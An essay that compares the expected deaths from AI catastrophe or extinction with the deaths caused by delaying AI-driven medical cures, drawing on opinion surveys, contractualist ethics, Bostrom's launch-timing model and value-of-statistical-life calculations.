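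In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about AI catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's more immediate harms. This supports the optimists, because it means that coverage can influence people. It also counts against a common fear among critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems.

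Public concern seems to have fallen even as campaigners said more about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reportedly found that concern about losing control of AI had dropped from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years. Differences in wording or sampling can exaggerate a change that large, so the real fall may be smaller.

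Worrying about a harm is also different from acting on it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, set out to measure which AI harms would make people act. In a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, its director planned experiments in Britain and the United States with eight conditions each. In the British experiment, whose results came out in March 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act.

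Environmental harms reportedly scored 100 on the resulting index, followed by job losses at 58, damage to human relationships at 38, and human extinction in last place at 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index scores the harms relative to one another, so a 14 need not mean that only 14 per cent of readers would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so they were not apathetic, but they found extinction a poor reason to get involved.

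Campaigners have tried to explain why the message is weak. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, describes three obstacles. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, as the abilities of AI systems might. And they can't connect the end of humanity to anything in their own lives. The paper therefore recommends talking about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

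According to CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the paper, messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public action. The people behind this work want stronger AI regulation, yet they advise their allies to lead with something else. Presumably they would use the extinction message if it worked.

Turnout at protests fits the surveys. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest demonstration so far, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is rough, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a march. But the data centre was easier to picture, since it had a site and a date for the planning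 meeting, and neighbours could imagine the effect on their electricity bills.

### Films, headlines and September 2026

A defender of the complaint could reply that several generations have seen wars against machines in films, and that people can remember those images for years without mentioning AI to a pollster. Headlines can then remind them of what they saw. People have no comparable images of a drug arriving three years late.

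The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because film-makers have also dramatised the wait for medicine. *Lorenzo's Oil* (1992) follows two parents who search for a treatment for their dying son. *Dallas Buyers Club* (2013) is about a man with AIDS who smuggles unapproved drugs into Texas. Both films make the harm done by slow medicine easy to picture. Films had also shown robots attacking people for decades by 2024, yet nine in ten British adults left AI off their lists that year.

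Events in September 2026 are stronger evidence for the defender. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Axios compares these people to airline passengers who hear from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A researcher may use such a figure to express deep uncertainty about a new technology, but a passenger would take it as a reason to get off the plane.

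That reaction might last. The British poll, the Seismic survey and the Social Change Lab trial all came before it. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some reason to expect a burst of coverage on this scale to raise concern. But view counts are a weak measure of belief, and they can include the same person several times. Axios also notes that Americans had been growing more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction.

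The complaint is about decision-makers, whom surveys of the public may miss. A message that doesn't move most voters can still persuade politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group, reportedly used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures, with a team of three. If warnings of extinction persuade ministers much more than the public, the public's indifference does little to help patients who would die from delay.

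But a politician's support for safety measures is not in itself evidence of bias. She may have pictured a burning city, or she may have multiplied a small probability by eight billion deaths and found the result alarming, and counting a bill's supporters can't show which. A defender of the complaint would have to show that she gives catastrophe more weight than its probability and toll justify, and gives deaths from delay less weight than they warrant.

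### A direct comparison

None of these studies compares deaths from AI with deaths from delaying it. Social Change Lab compared extinction with other harms AI might cause, such as pollution and unemployment. Rethink Priorities compared AI with other possible causes of human extinction. A person could rank extinction last among the harms of AI and still find it more vivid than deaths from waiting longer for a cure.

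A Gallup poll from October 2025 comes a little closer to answering this question. It found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The only drawback the question mentioned was slower development, and it did not mention patients. An optimist could reasonably say that the result illustrates the complaint that people find an AI catastrophe more vivid than deaths from delay.

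A better experiment would use the same number of expected deaths for both groups of victims. Researchers could ask participants to vote for or against a five-year slowdown that would prevent some deaths in an AI disaster and cause others by delaying a cure. They could describe the disaster as a 1 per cent chance of 100 million deaths, which comes to a million expected deaths. Each participant would read one of four versions, chosen at random.

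| Version | Deaths that the slowdown would cause | Deaths that the slowdown would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Steady toll | About 1 million patients, almost for certain | A 1 per cent chance of 100 million in an AI disaster |
| Matched gamble | A 1 per cent chance of 100 million patients | A 1 per cent chance of 100 million in an AI disaster |
| Vivid patient | The matched gamble, with a photograph and story of one patient | The matched gamble, in plain words |
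| Vivid disaster | The matched gamble, in plain words | The matched gamble, with a short film of the disaster |

The matched gamble is the fairest test because the numbers and probabilities are the same on both sides. Participants who care only about expected deaths should split roughly evenly, so if most vote for the slowdown, they are giving the victims of AI extra weight. The steady toll version would show whether people also react to the difference between a predictable number of deaths and a rare disaster. The last two versions would show how much a picture can shift the vote in either direction.

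A lopsided vote wouldn't by itself show that people found one group of victims more vivid, because some participants may think that building a machine that kills people is morally worse than failing to cure them. The researchers should therefore also ask how easily participants could picture each group of victims, and check whether those who found the disaster easier to picture were the ones who voted to slow down. Inviting participants to split an optional donation between a patients' charity and a group campaigning for slower AI would show whether their answers hold when real money is involved.

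Such an experiment would have to be large. If the effect of vividness is as small as the pooled correlation of 0.05, a comparison of just two versions would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The first Rokia study had 121 participants, enough to reliably detect only an effect about five times as strong. Politicians and their advisers would be the most interesting people to test, but nobody could recruit thousands of them, so a small study of officials would be informative only if vividness had a large effect on them.

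The figures in the table describe a recoverable disaster because extinction is harder to fit into the same design. Eight billion deaths with a probability of one in 8,000 also come to a million expected deaths, but few people have much feeling for a chance that small. Researchers could use a higher probability and proportionally more patient deaths, but many participants might not believe in a cure that saved hundreds of millions of lives.

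### Patients who can campaign

Patients can also speak up and make the harm from delay visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Their protest forced the agency to confront the kind of delay that people supposedly overlook.

Serious illnesses often have charities with staff, donors and mailing lists, and parents can bring a sick child to a hearing. Jenni and Loewenstein argued that if identified victims count for more, a policy's advocates have an incentive to display the people it would save and to stress that nobody knows who would benefit from the alternative. They noted that opponents of a trade agreement in the 1990s had done something similar by naming workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could speak only of jobs that would probably appear.

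The failed replications suggest that showing a victim's face and name adds less to such a campaign than charities believe. Organisation may matter more, because a patients' group can return to the same committee every year and its members can vote against a senator who ignores them.

Some victims of delay can campaign through patients' groups, but people without a diagnosis have no reason to join one. Everyone alive is a possible victim of extinction from AI and could campaign as one, but hardly anyone has. A woman who carries the gene for Huntington's disease can tell a senator what five more years of waiting would mean for her, while a PauseAI protester can say only that AI might kill them both.

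## Does it matter morally that a victim cannot be identified?

The larger experiments suggest that people feel much the same about identified and statistical victims, but people may still have different obligations to them. A woman who carries the gene for Huntington's disease might have a stronger moral claim on a senator than somebody who might die in an AI catastrophe. If so, the two groups' claims would be unequal even though nobody can name in advance who will die in either.

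Some wrongs are done to a particular person. Caspar Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) gives examples such as feeding someone contaminated meat or ignoring their distress signal. It is harder to say who is wronged when the victims are statistical. When a minister cuts the budget for road barriers, nobody can yet complain of having been left to die. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* says that many people also think they have stronger obligations to identified victims. It gives the example of Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 from donors.

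The common belief that identified victims have a stronger claim to rescue may be mistaken. Suppose two boats have capsized and a lifeguard can reach only one before the people in the water drown. Amy is alone beside one boat. Five of the sailing club's 100 other members are beside the other, but nobody on shore knows which five. If the lifeguard goes to Amy because he knows who she is, he saves one person and five die. If somebody then finds the sign-out sheet and reads him the five names, nothing changes for anyone in the water, so it is hard to believe that those five now have a stronger claim to rescue.

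The basic case for giving identified and statistical victims equal weight is that whether a victim is identified depends on what other people know, and their ignorance makes her death no less bad for her. Hare's *The Limits of Kindness*, according to a review, starts from the idea that a minimally decent person sees an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer it. It seems natural to add that the decent person need not know whose welfare it is. Philosophers argued on both sides in the collection *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), to which Hare contributed.

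However, the lifeguard knows that five people will drown, while a government deciding about AI doesn't know whether anyone will die because of its decision. Philosophers who study risk disagree about how much this difference matters.

### Justifying a policy to each person

Much of the disagreement takes place within contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. As Emma Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, contractualists hold that an act is right only if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only to what a principle would do to them personally, and they can't pool their objections. So the objections of a hundred people with headaches cannot outweigh the objection of one person who will otherwise die.

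Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows the appeal of this rule with a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but doing so will make its passengers late. Intuitively, she must stop it however many passengers there are. But if small delays could be added up to outweigh a death, she should let the man die if there were enough passengers.

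Contractualists disagree about how to assess risk. *Ex ante* contractualists compare each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *Ex post* contractualists consider what would happen to whoever ends up in each position, such as "the person who would die without treatment". Suppose exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, nobody can tell who, and a pill that would prevent the death makes everyone who takes it nauseous. In Curran's version of this case, each person would rather run the tiny risk than suffer the nausea, so everybody has an ex ante complaint against the pill. Ex post, the complaint of the person who would die outweighs any of the million complaints about nausea, which favors giving the pill.

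Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends an ex ante approach, and its two vaccine cases show the appeal. One vaccine leaves every child with the same small risk and greatly improves everyone's prospects. The other is certain to fail 1,000 identified children, who gain nothing from it and could reasonably demand a different vaccine that protected everybody less completely.

Frick argues from cases like these that identified lives have priority in principle. Rüger thinks the argument is unsound and recommends a modified ex post approach. The case of the capsized boats gives a reason to share his doubts. Before the sign-out sheet is found, each of the 100 club members has a 5 per cent chance of being in the water, while Amy is certain to drown without help. A lifeguard who compares their prospects one by one must go to Amy. Once he hears the names, five people are as certain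 to drown as she is, and he can turn round and save the greater number. An ex post contractualist would have sent him to the five from the start.

The ex post approach has problems too. Almost any large public project will kill somebody, and *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, contractualists will struggle to justify most public policy. If they can object only on the basis of expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up harms and benefits. Hare, in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, criticises ex post theories because they sometimes imply that people should not do what is best in expectation for everybody, as in the case of the pill.

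John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a conflict between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. He thinks ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of those intuitions.

### One patient against everybody

The same conflict arises over AI. Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 1 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people, and that slowing down would remove that risk. Slowing down would also delay a cure, giving one patient, Maria, a 30 per cent chance of dying because of the delay. We know Maria's name and diagnosis, but not whether she will be harmed, so she is a statistical victim like everybody else.

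Everyone can complain that going ahead adds one percentage point to their risk of death. Maria can complain that slowing down adds 30 points to hers, or 29 after subtracting the extinction risk it spares her. Her complaint is by far the largest, so an ex ante contractualist who makes only pairwise comparisons will go ahead. Someone who adds up expected deaths will slow down, because going ahead adds 80 million expected deaths and slowing down adds 0.3.

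The contractualist goes ahead for the sake of one patient, so more patients would make no difference. The person adding up expected deaths would change sides only if about 267 million patients, one in every 30 people alive, ran the same risk as Maria.

An ex post contractualist's answer depends on whether people share a single risk or face separate ones. With separate risks of 1 per cent, about 80 million people would almost certainly die, and each would have a much stronger complaint than Maria, who will probably survive. With a single risk of extinction, either all eight billion people would die or none would. Each of their possible complaints of death counts for only a hundredth of its full strength, because the slowdown changes the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

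| How to judge the choice | Everyone shares one 1 per cent risk | Everyone runs a separate 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected deaths | Slow down | Slow down |
| Compare complaints one by one, ex ante | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Compare complaints one by one, ex post | Go ahead | Slow down |

Nobody can identify the victims in any of these cases, yet the moral judgments differ. People can agree that the victims in both groups cannot be identified and still disagree about whose claims are stronger.

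Curran reaches a similar result with an AI example. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that will cut a country's risk of a fatal AI disaster from one in a million to five in ten million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. She argues that both kinds of contractualist should fund the treatment, because the philanthropist cannot tell the ten that he expects anybody to die if he saves them.

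Curran says the citizens' complaints are weak mainly because the philanthropist's money changes each citizen's chance of death by very little. The size of the original risk matters less. A coordinated slowdown might change people's chances much more. If the risk of extinction is 70 per cent, as the OpenAI researcher estimated, and a slowdown would cut it to 30, even Maria should want the slowdown, since her overall chance of dying would be 51 per cent with it and 70 per cent without it. The contractualist argument for going ahead works only if slowing down would reduce each person's risk by much less than it would increase some patients' risk.

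It also has an awkward consequence, which Curran considers. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either protect the city, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or treat one dying patient elsewhere. Pairwise comparison favours the patient, but most people would expect a responsible government to protect the city.

Curran offers contractualists some defences. A country that protects many towns against many hazards can be confident that some of its schemes will save lives, and an evacuation plan is likely to prove useful eventually even if the volcano doesn't erupt this year. She admits that the first defence is incomplete. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worthwhile, but a complaint that counts for 70 per cent of its full strength is still weaker than the complaint of one patient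 facing near-certain death. The first defence also helps little with extinction, since a slowdown is a single measure against a single event.

Some philosophers let smaller claims add up only when they are serious enough compared with the largest one. On this view, ten people facing paralysis in all four limbs might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing headaches could. Under Curran's test, a smaller harm counts only if you could permissibly refuse to bear it yourself when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. A man who sees a child choking across a dangerous road should cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Curran therefore concludes that tiny risks of death don't add up against a near-certain death.

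A risk of 1 per cent is much larger than that. It seems permissible for someone to refuse a 1 per cent chance of death when accepting it would lower a stranger's risk by 30 percentage points. If so, we can add together the complaints of eight billion people, and they easily outweigh Maria's. This verdict seems the most plausible because it gives weight to the concentration of risk without exposing all of humanity to a 1 per cent risk of extinction for one person's benefit.

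Maria's complaint also depends on how much life she would gain. If the cure would give her only two more years, she loses about seven months in expectation from a 30 per cent chance of missing it. A child with 70 years ahead loses more than eight months from a 1 per cent risk of extinction, so the child would have the stronger complaint.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom also argues that some people have more to lose from delay than others. The elderly and the ill are less likely than the young and healthy to survive a long wait for safer systems. He thinks people with poor lives could rationally accept a higher risk of death for a chance at the abundance AI might bring. Other things being equal, the old, sick and poor should therefore prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

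Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, would then favour an earlier date than someone who weighs everybody's interests equally. Bostrom argues that poor countries are not an exception, even though their populations are younger and might seem able to wait longer. People there still have fewer years left on average, he says, because their youth only partly offsets their lower life expectancy.

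The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks 70 years make a full life and later years add little. On that view, an early launch mainly endangers the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, and Bostrom accepts that the best date would be significantly later. He rejects the view because old age might no longer bring illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

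That study shows that very old patients value staying alive, which supports Bostrom's case against disregarding them. But people who won't trade five weeks of life for excellent health may be equally reluctant to risk all the time they have left on an early launch, even if success would bring them many more years as well as excellent health. Bostrom notes that people's preferences can depart from their narrow self-interest, for example when a grandmother favours a later launch for her grandchild's sake.

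The benefits also might not reach the poor. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he doesn't examine the question in his paper. A poor farmer who shares the full risk of extinction but gets the medicine 20 years after everyone else has a much weaker reason to hurry than the argument suggests.

Still, Bostrom's point supports part of the complaint about neglected patients. In a footnote, he imagines that the decision to launch always rests with people who are neither very old nor very sick. Each generation of decision-makers would have a personal reason to wait, so they could keep postponing the launch. A healthy 50-year-old minister might undervalue a dying patient's need for speed because she does not share it, whether or not she knows who the patient is.

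### Killing 97 per cent of people

In Bostrom's simplest model, average life expectancy rises as long as the risk of universal death is below 97 per cent, because the survivors would live so long. In footnote 21, Bostrom adds that the percentage could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

An online critic based an objection on that footnote, comparing two deals. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 3 per cent chance that everyone enjoys a very long life. In the second, AI is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and the other 3 per cent enjoy very long lives. Each person has the same chance of dying in both deals, and with eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 7.76 billion in both.

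Most people would find the second deal monstrous. But it leaves 240 million survivors who could have children and carry on whatever was valuable in human life, while the first will probably leave none. The critic concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse still.

Bostrom warns in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Replying to the critic, he said the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under certain assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. A lottery gives everyone equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, and some people care about equality in outcomes as well as in chances.

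These replies expose a gap in the objection. The second deal might horrify us because of features the first lacks, such as deliberate slaughter or a few people benefiting from the deaths of the rest. The first deal could then be worse in one respect, the loss of future generations, without being worse overall.

A fairer comparison keeps the act the same and uses a smaller risk. Suppose a company can launch either a system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone or one that is certain to kill 80 million people at random, so that the expected deaths are equal. It is hard to imagine a government approving the second system, however good its medicines, and anyone who would forbid it but permit the first needs to explain why.

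One explanation, from Curran, is that expected numbers matter only so far as they reflect what we really expect to happen. A minister who approves the first system can reasonably expect nobody to die, but one who approves the second knows it will kill 80 million people. Someone who cares about humanity's survival can reply that the second system would leave 99 per cent of people alive, whereas the first carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Two systems with equal expected deaths are therefore not always morally equal, and people who agree on that can still disagree about which is worse.

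A gamble that raises average life expectancy may still lower it for some people. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years in expectation, slightly more than the 40 remaining years that Bostrom takes as the average without superintelligence. But a child who already has 70 years to look forward to would lose 28 years in expectation.

### Does blocking a cure harm patients?

A minister who approves a deadly AI system seems to be doing something to its victims. People in another forum dispute disagreed about whether a minister who slows AI does something to the patients who die waiting for a cure, or merely fails to help them. A supporter of faster AI argued that anybody who stops a cure from arriving in time harms those patients, and that calling the cure a "foregone benefit" does not change the fact that they died.

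An opponent answered that you can sue a factory whose chemicals gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure, or an agency that refused her a grant. You might be angry with them, but the disease killed you. The opponent thought this mattered because a policy that harms people has to meet a higher standard than one that fails to save them, so describing regulation as harmful would place an unfair burden on its supporters.

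The supporter replied that a gunman who forces a surgeon not to operate clearly harms the patient, and that a government that forcibly stopped AI companies from speeding up medicine would likewise harm patients. The opponent agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that this is because he uses force, since a surgeon who walks away halfway through an operation also harms his patient. On the opponent's account, forcing a scientist to retire harms her but doesn't harm the people who might have benefited from her discoveries. The supporter cared about whether people died whom a different policy would have saved, and thought it irrelevant whether they could sue.

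The gunman is a fair comparison only if the operation endangers nobody else. Suppose the surgeon's equipment had a 1 per cent chance of blowing up the hospital. A policeman who stopped the operation would prevent a rescue by force, and the patient might die, but the policeman would hardly wrong the patient as the gunman does, because the other people in the building have a right not to face that danger. How closely a slowdown resembles the policeman's act depends on how dangerous AI is, and the supporter of faster AI conceded that the case for speed relies heavily on the risk being low.

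The law on damages can't settle the matter either. Hare holds that one way to wrong a person is to fail to do something good for her, so patients could have a legitimate grievance even if regulators only failed to help them. The distinction between causing harm and failing to help probably gives some extra weight to the people an AI system might kill, because the company that builds it would be creating the danger, whereas the regulator did not create the disease. But it would be odd to treat that extra weight as unlimited. If a slowdown would certainly lead to the deaths of ten million patients and save ten people from an AI accident, a government that chose it could not excuse itself on the grounds that disease caused the deaths.

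### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. They are not statistical victims, because a person who never exists cannot die. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss.

If a catastrophe killed eight billion people, a billion would survive in a world of nine billion, but nobody would survive in a world of eight billion. On what some philosophers call an *equivalence view*, the catastrophe is equally bad in both worlds, because the same number of people die in the same way and extinction leaves nobody to miss the future. On a *further-loss view*, extinction is worse because it also prevents all the happiness, art and discovery of later generations.

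The equivalence and further-loss views differ most clearly when nobody dies early. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would die out without a catastrophe. People who hold an equivalence view would see nothing wrong with that, provided the decision harmed no one. Those who hold a further-loss view would still regret that nobody would be alive in the centuries that followed.

If we count future people, their interests can outweigh all other considerations. Curran reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give 100 trillion as a very conservative estimate of the expected number of future people. If extinction would prevent all those lives, and each counts the same as a life saved today, then removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth as much as saving a trillion lives. At the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, it would take about 16,000 years for that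 many people to die. The supporter of faster AI in the forum dispute objected that such reasoning makes everyone now alive negligible.

Contractualists have a different reason to resist it. Nobody can complain about never having existed, and even a possible future person with some claim to exist would have only a tiny chance of being the one who benefits. According to Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, such claims are therefore extremely weak, and a contractualist should put the world's poorest people first, since aid reliably does them a lot of good. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets.

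The advice on AI can reverse depending on whether we count possible future generations. In his paper on timing, Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he usually recommends a modest delay or none. He leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper showed that if we count them, even a very long delay in technological development could be best if it made extinction less likely.

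AI complicates the further-loss view because the systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. Another forum writer argued that a utilitarian who counts all conscious beings equally cannot assume that this future would be worse than a human one. The writer added that many people who want to delay AI are actually motivated by attachment to the human species. A critic replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences that matter morally. With AI, anyone who counts the lost future as a harm has to judge whether the machines would enjoy the future they built, a question that would not arise if an asteroid sterilised the Earth.

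## How do the two groups of deaths compare in one calculation?

When a transport ministry decides whether to straighten a dangerous bend, its economists estimate how many deaths the work would prevent, but they aren't expected to say whose. Analysts treat the possible victims of a global catastrophe the same way, comparing the expected deaths with the cost of preventing them.

A dispute over a particle collider shows how much it can matter to count expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would absorb ordinary matter until they had consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that similar collisions happen naturally in space, and would have destroyed the Moon or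 a noticeable number of stars if the danger were large. One team concluded that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and called this safe.

Kent multiplied that figure by the world's population, then about six billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. Another team's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it obvious that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, however interesting the physics. The leader of a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN called the multiplication "absurd". But a risk that each person can reasonably ignore may still be too large to impose on six billion people. Most people do ignore a personal risk of two in 100 million, which is roughly an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year.

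The 120 deaths were an upper limit, because the physicists had shown only that the risk could not be larger, and Kent accepted that it might be zero. Nobody has a similar limit for AI, because no natural experiment has been testing it for billions of years. The percentages that AI researchers quote are personal estimates, which could be too high or too low.

Kent also looked at British rules for radioactive waste, under which a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable. He argued that the same standard, applied consistently, would forbid any yearly risk above about one in a million billion of killing everybody. Advanced AI would surely fail that test. Kent conceded that large enough benefits can justify a risk. A cure for cancer is a much larger benefit than a better understanding of nuclear matter, so a fair calculation has to include the patients it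 would save.

### The price of a small risk

Governments usually put a price on deaths before they compare them with other costs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it from surveys, or from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, without needing to know who would have died.

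The economist Jones (2025) applied this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US economic output per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Americans could justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of their income on it every year, provided the spending reduced the risk.

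The spending might not work, so Jones built a model that allows for waste. In his main case, no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1 per cent risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove only a quarter of it. The best policy is still to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade. He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

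Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of one by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using a low value of $7 million a life, and discounting heavily because the benefit comes later, they value the benefit at $646 billion.

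The calculation's weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge collection of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But nobody can measure the true figure, and if it were 0.05 points, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the package would fail their own test.

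Neither calculation is an argument for slowing AI. Jones assumes that companies will develop it anyway and asks how much to spend on safety. Shulman and Thornley's package includes vaccines, protective equipment and research on AI safety, and they also warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of cures. A government that slowed AI would have to count the deaths caused by the delay as well. If it valued those patients' lives at $10 million each too, that value would cancel out and the comparison would depend only on the number of deaths on each side.

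Comparing the numbers of deaths directly also avoids a problem with putting a dollar value on them. Martin and Pindyck (2019) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that the value of a statistical life describes small changes in risk, and that applying it to a country's whole population can give a total larger than decades of national output. At Jones's figure of $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth about 118 years of output. Even a 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger than the one in 10,000 that researchers often ask about, so his $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent risk is a rough guide at best.

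### A one-year delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If delaying AI by a year also delays its medical benefits by a year, and those benefits would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of all deaths, then the delay leads to *f* × 62 million extra deaths. The total over the whole period is the same if the cures arrive gradually over 20 years, because the delay pushes each one back by a year.

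About 8.3 billion people could die in an extinction. A delay therefore leaves expected deaths unchanged when it reduces the probability of extinction by *f* × 62 million ÷ 8.3 billion.

| Share of deaths that AI medicine would prevent | Delay deaths from one year | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 percentage points |
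| 50% | 31 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

The exact population makes little difference. Shulman and Thornley cite projections that it will stay below nine billion until 2035, and with nine billion people the bottom figure would be 0.69 points instead of 0.75.

The break-even figure depends only on estimates of what AI can cure and of how much safer a delay would make it, so identifying the victims would not change the figure.

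Whether a year's delay could achieve such a reduction depends partly on how large the risk is now. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Starting from 10 per cent, a delay would have to reduce the risk to 9.25 per cent if AI could prevent every death, or to 9.925 per cent if it could prevent a tenth of them. Many people will think those reductions sound easy to achieve. But someone who thinks the risk is only 0.5 per cent, and who expects AI to end all disease and ageing, should oppose the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. Removing the entire risk would save 41.5 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 62 million people who would die because of the delay.

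A delay could also make AI more dangerous, for instance if careful companies stopped while a reckless one caught up. The delay would then add deaths to both groups.

The threshold is a little too high if extinction remains likely. Earlier cures save nobody in a world where AI then kills everyone, so a 20 per cent risk of extinction reduces the expected number of delay deaths by a fifth. The bottom figure in the table would fall from 0.75 to 0.6 points. It would fall further if clinical trials were the main constraint on new cures, because a year's delay to AI might delay the cures by only a few months.

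For a recoverable disaster, the threshold is far higher. If the worst AI could do was kill 100 million people, a one-year delay would have to cut the probability of that disaster by 62 percentage points to offset 62 million deaths from the delay, or by 6.2 points to offset 6.2 million. A takeover that killed nobody would not count in this calculation at all, although most people would think it terrible to lose control of their future permanently. The argument for delay based on expected deaths therefore depends mainly on the risk of extinction, or of a takeover nearly as deadly.

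A longer delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more. A five-year delay would cause up to 310 million deaths, and the risk would have to fall by about 3.7 percentage points to offset them. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a finished system to study, stay fairly quick for about another year, and then slow down. If he is right, the first year of a pause at that stage might save far more lives than it lost, while the fifth might lose more than it saved. A year's delay today would probably reduce the risk less than a year's delay then, because researchers would be working on weaker systems than the one they are worried about.

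### Where 97 per cent comes from

A threshold below 1 per cent seems hard to reconcile with the 97 per cent in Bostrom's simplest model. In that model *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, and a launch raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The 40 is the average number of years people have left without superintelligence. Bostrom subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the result. The 1,400 is how many years people would live on average if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives just under 3 per cent, so a launch needs only about a 3 per cent chance of success to match the 40 years on average.

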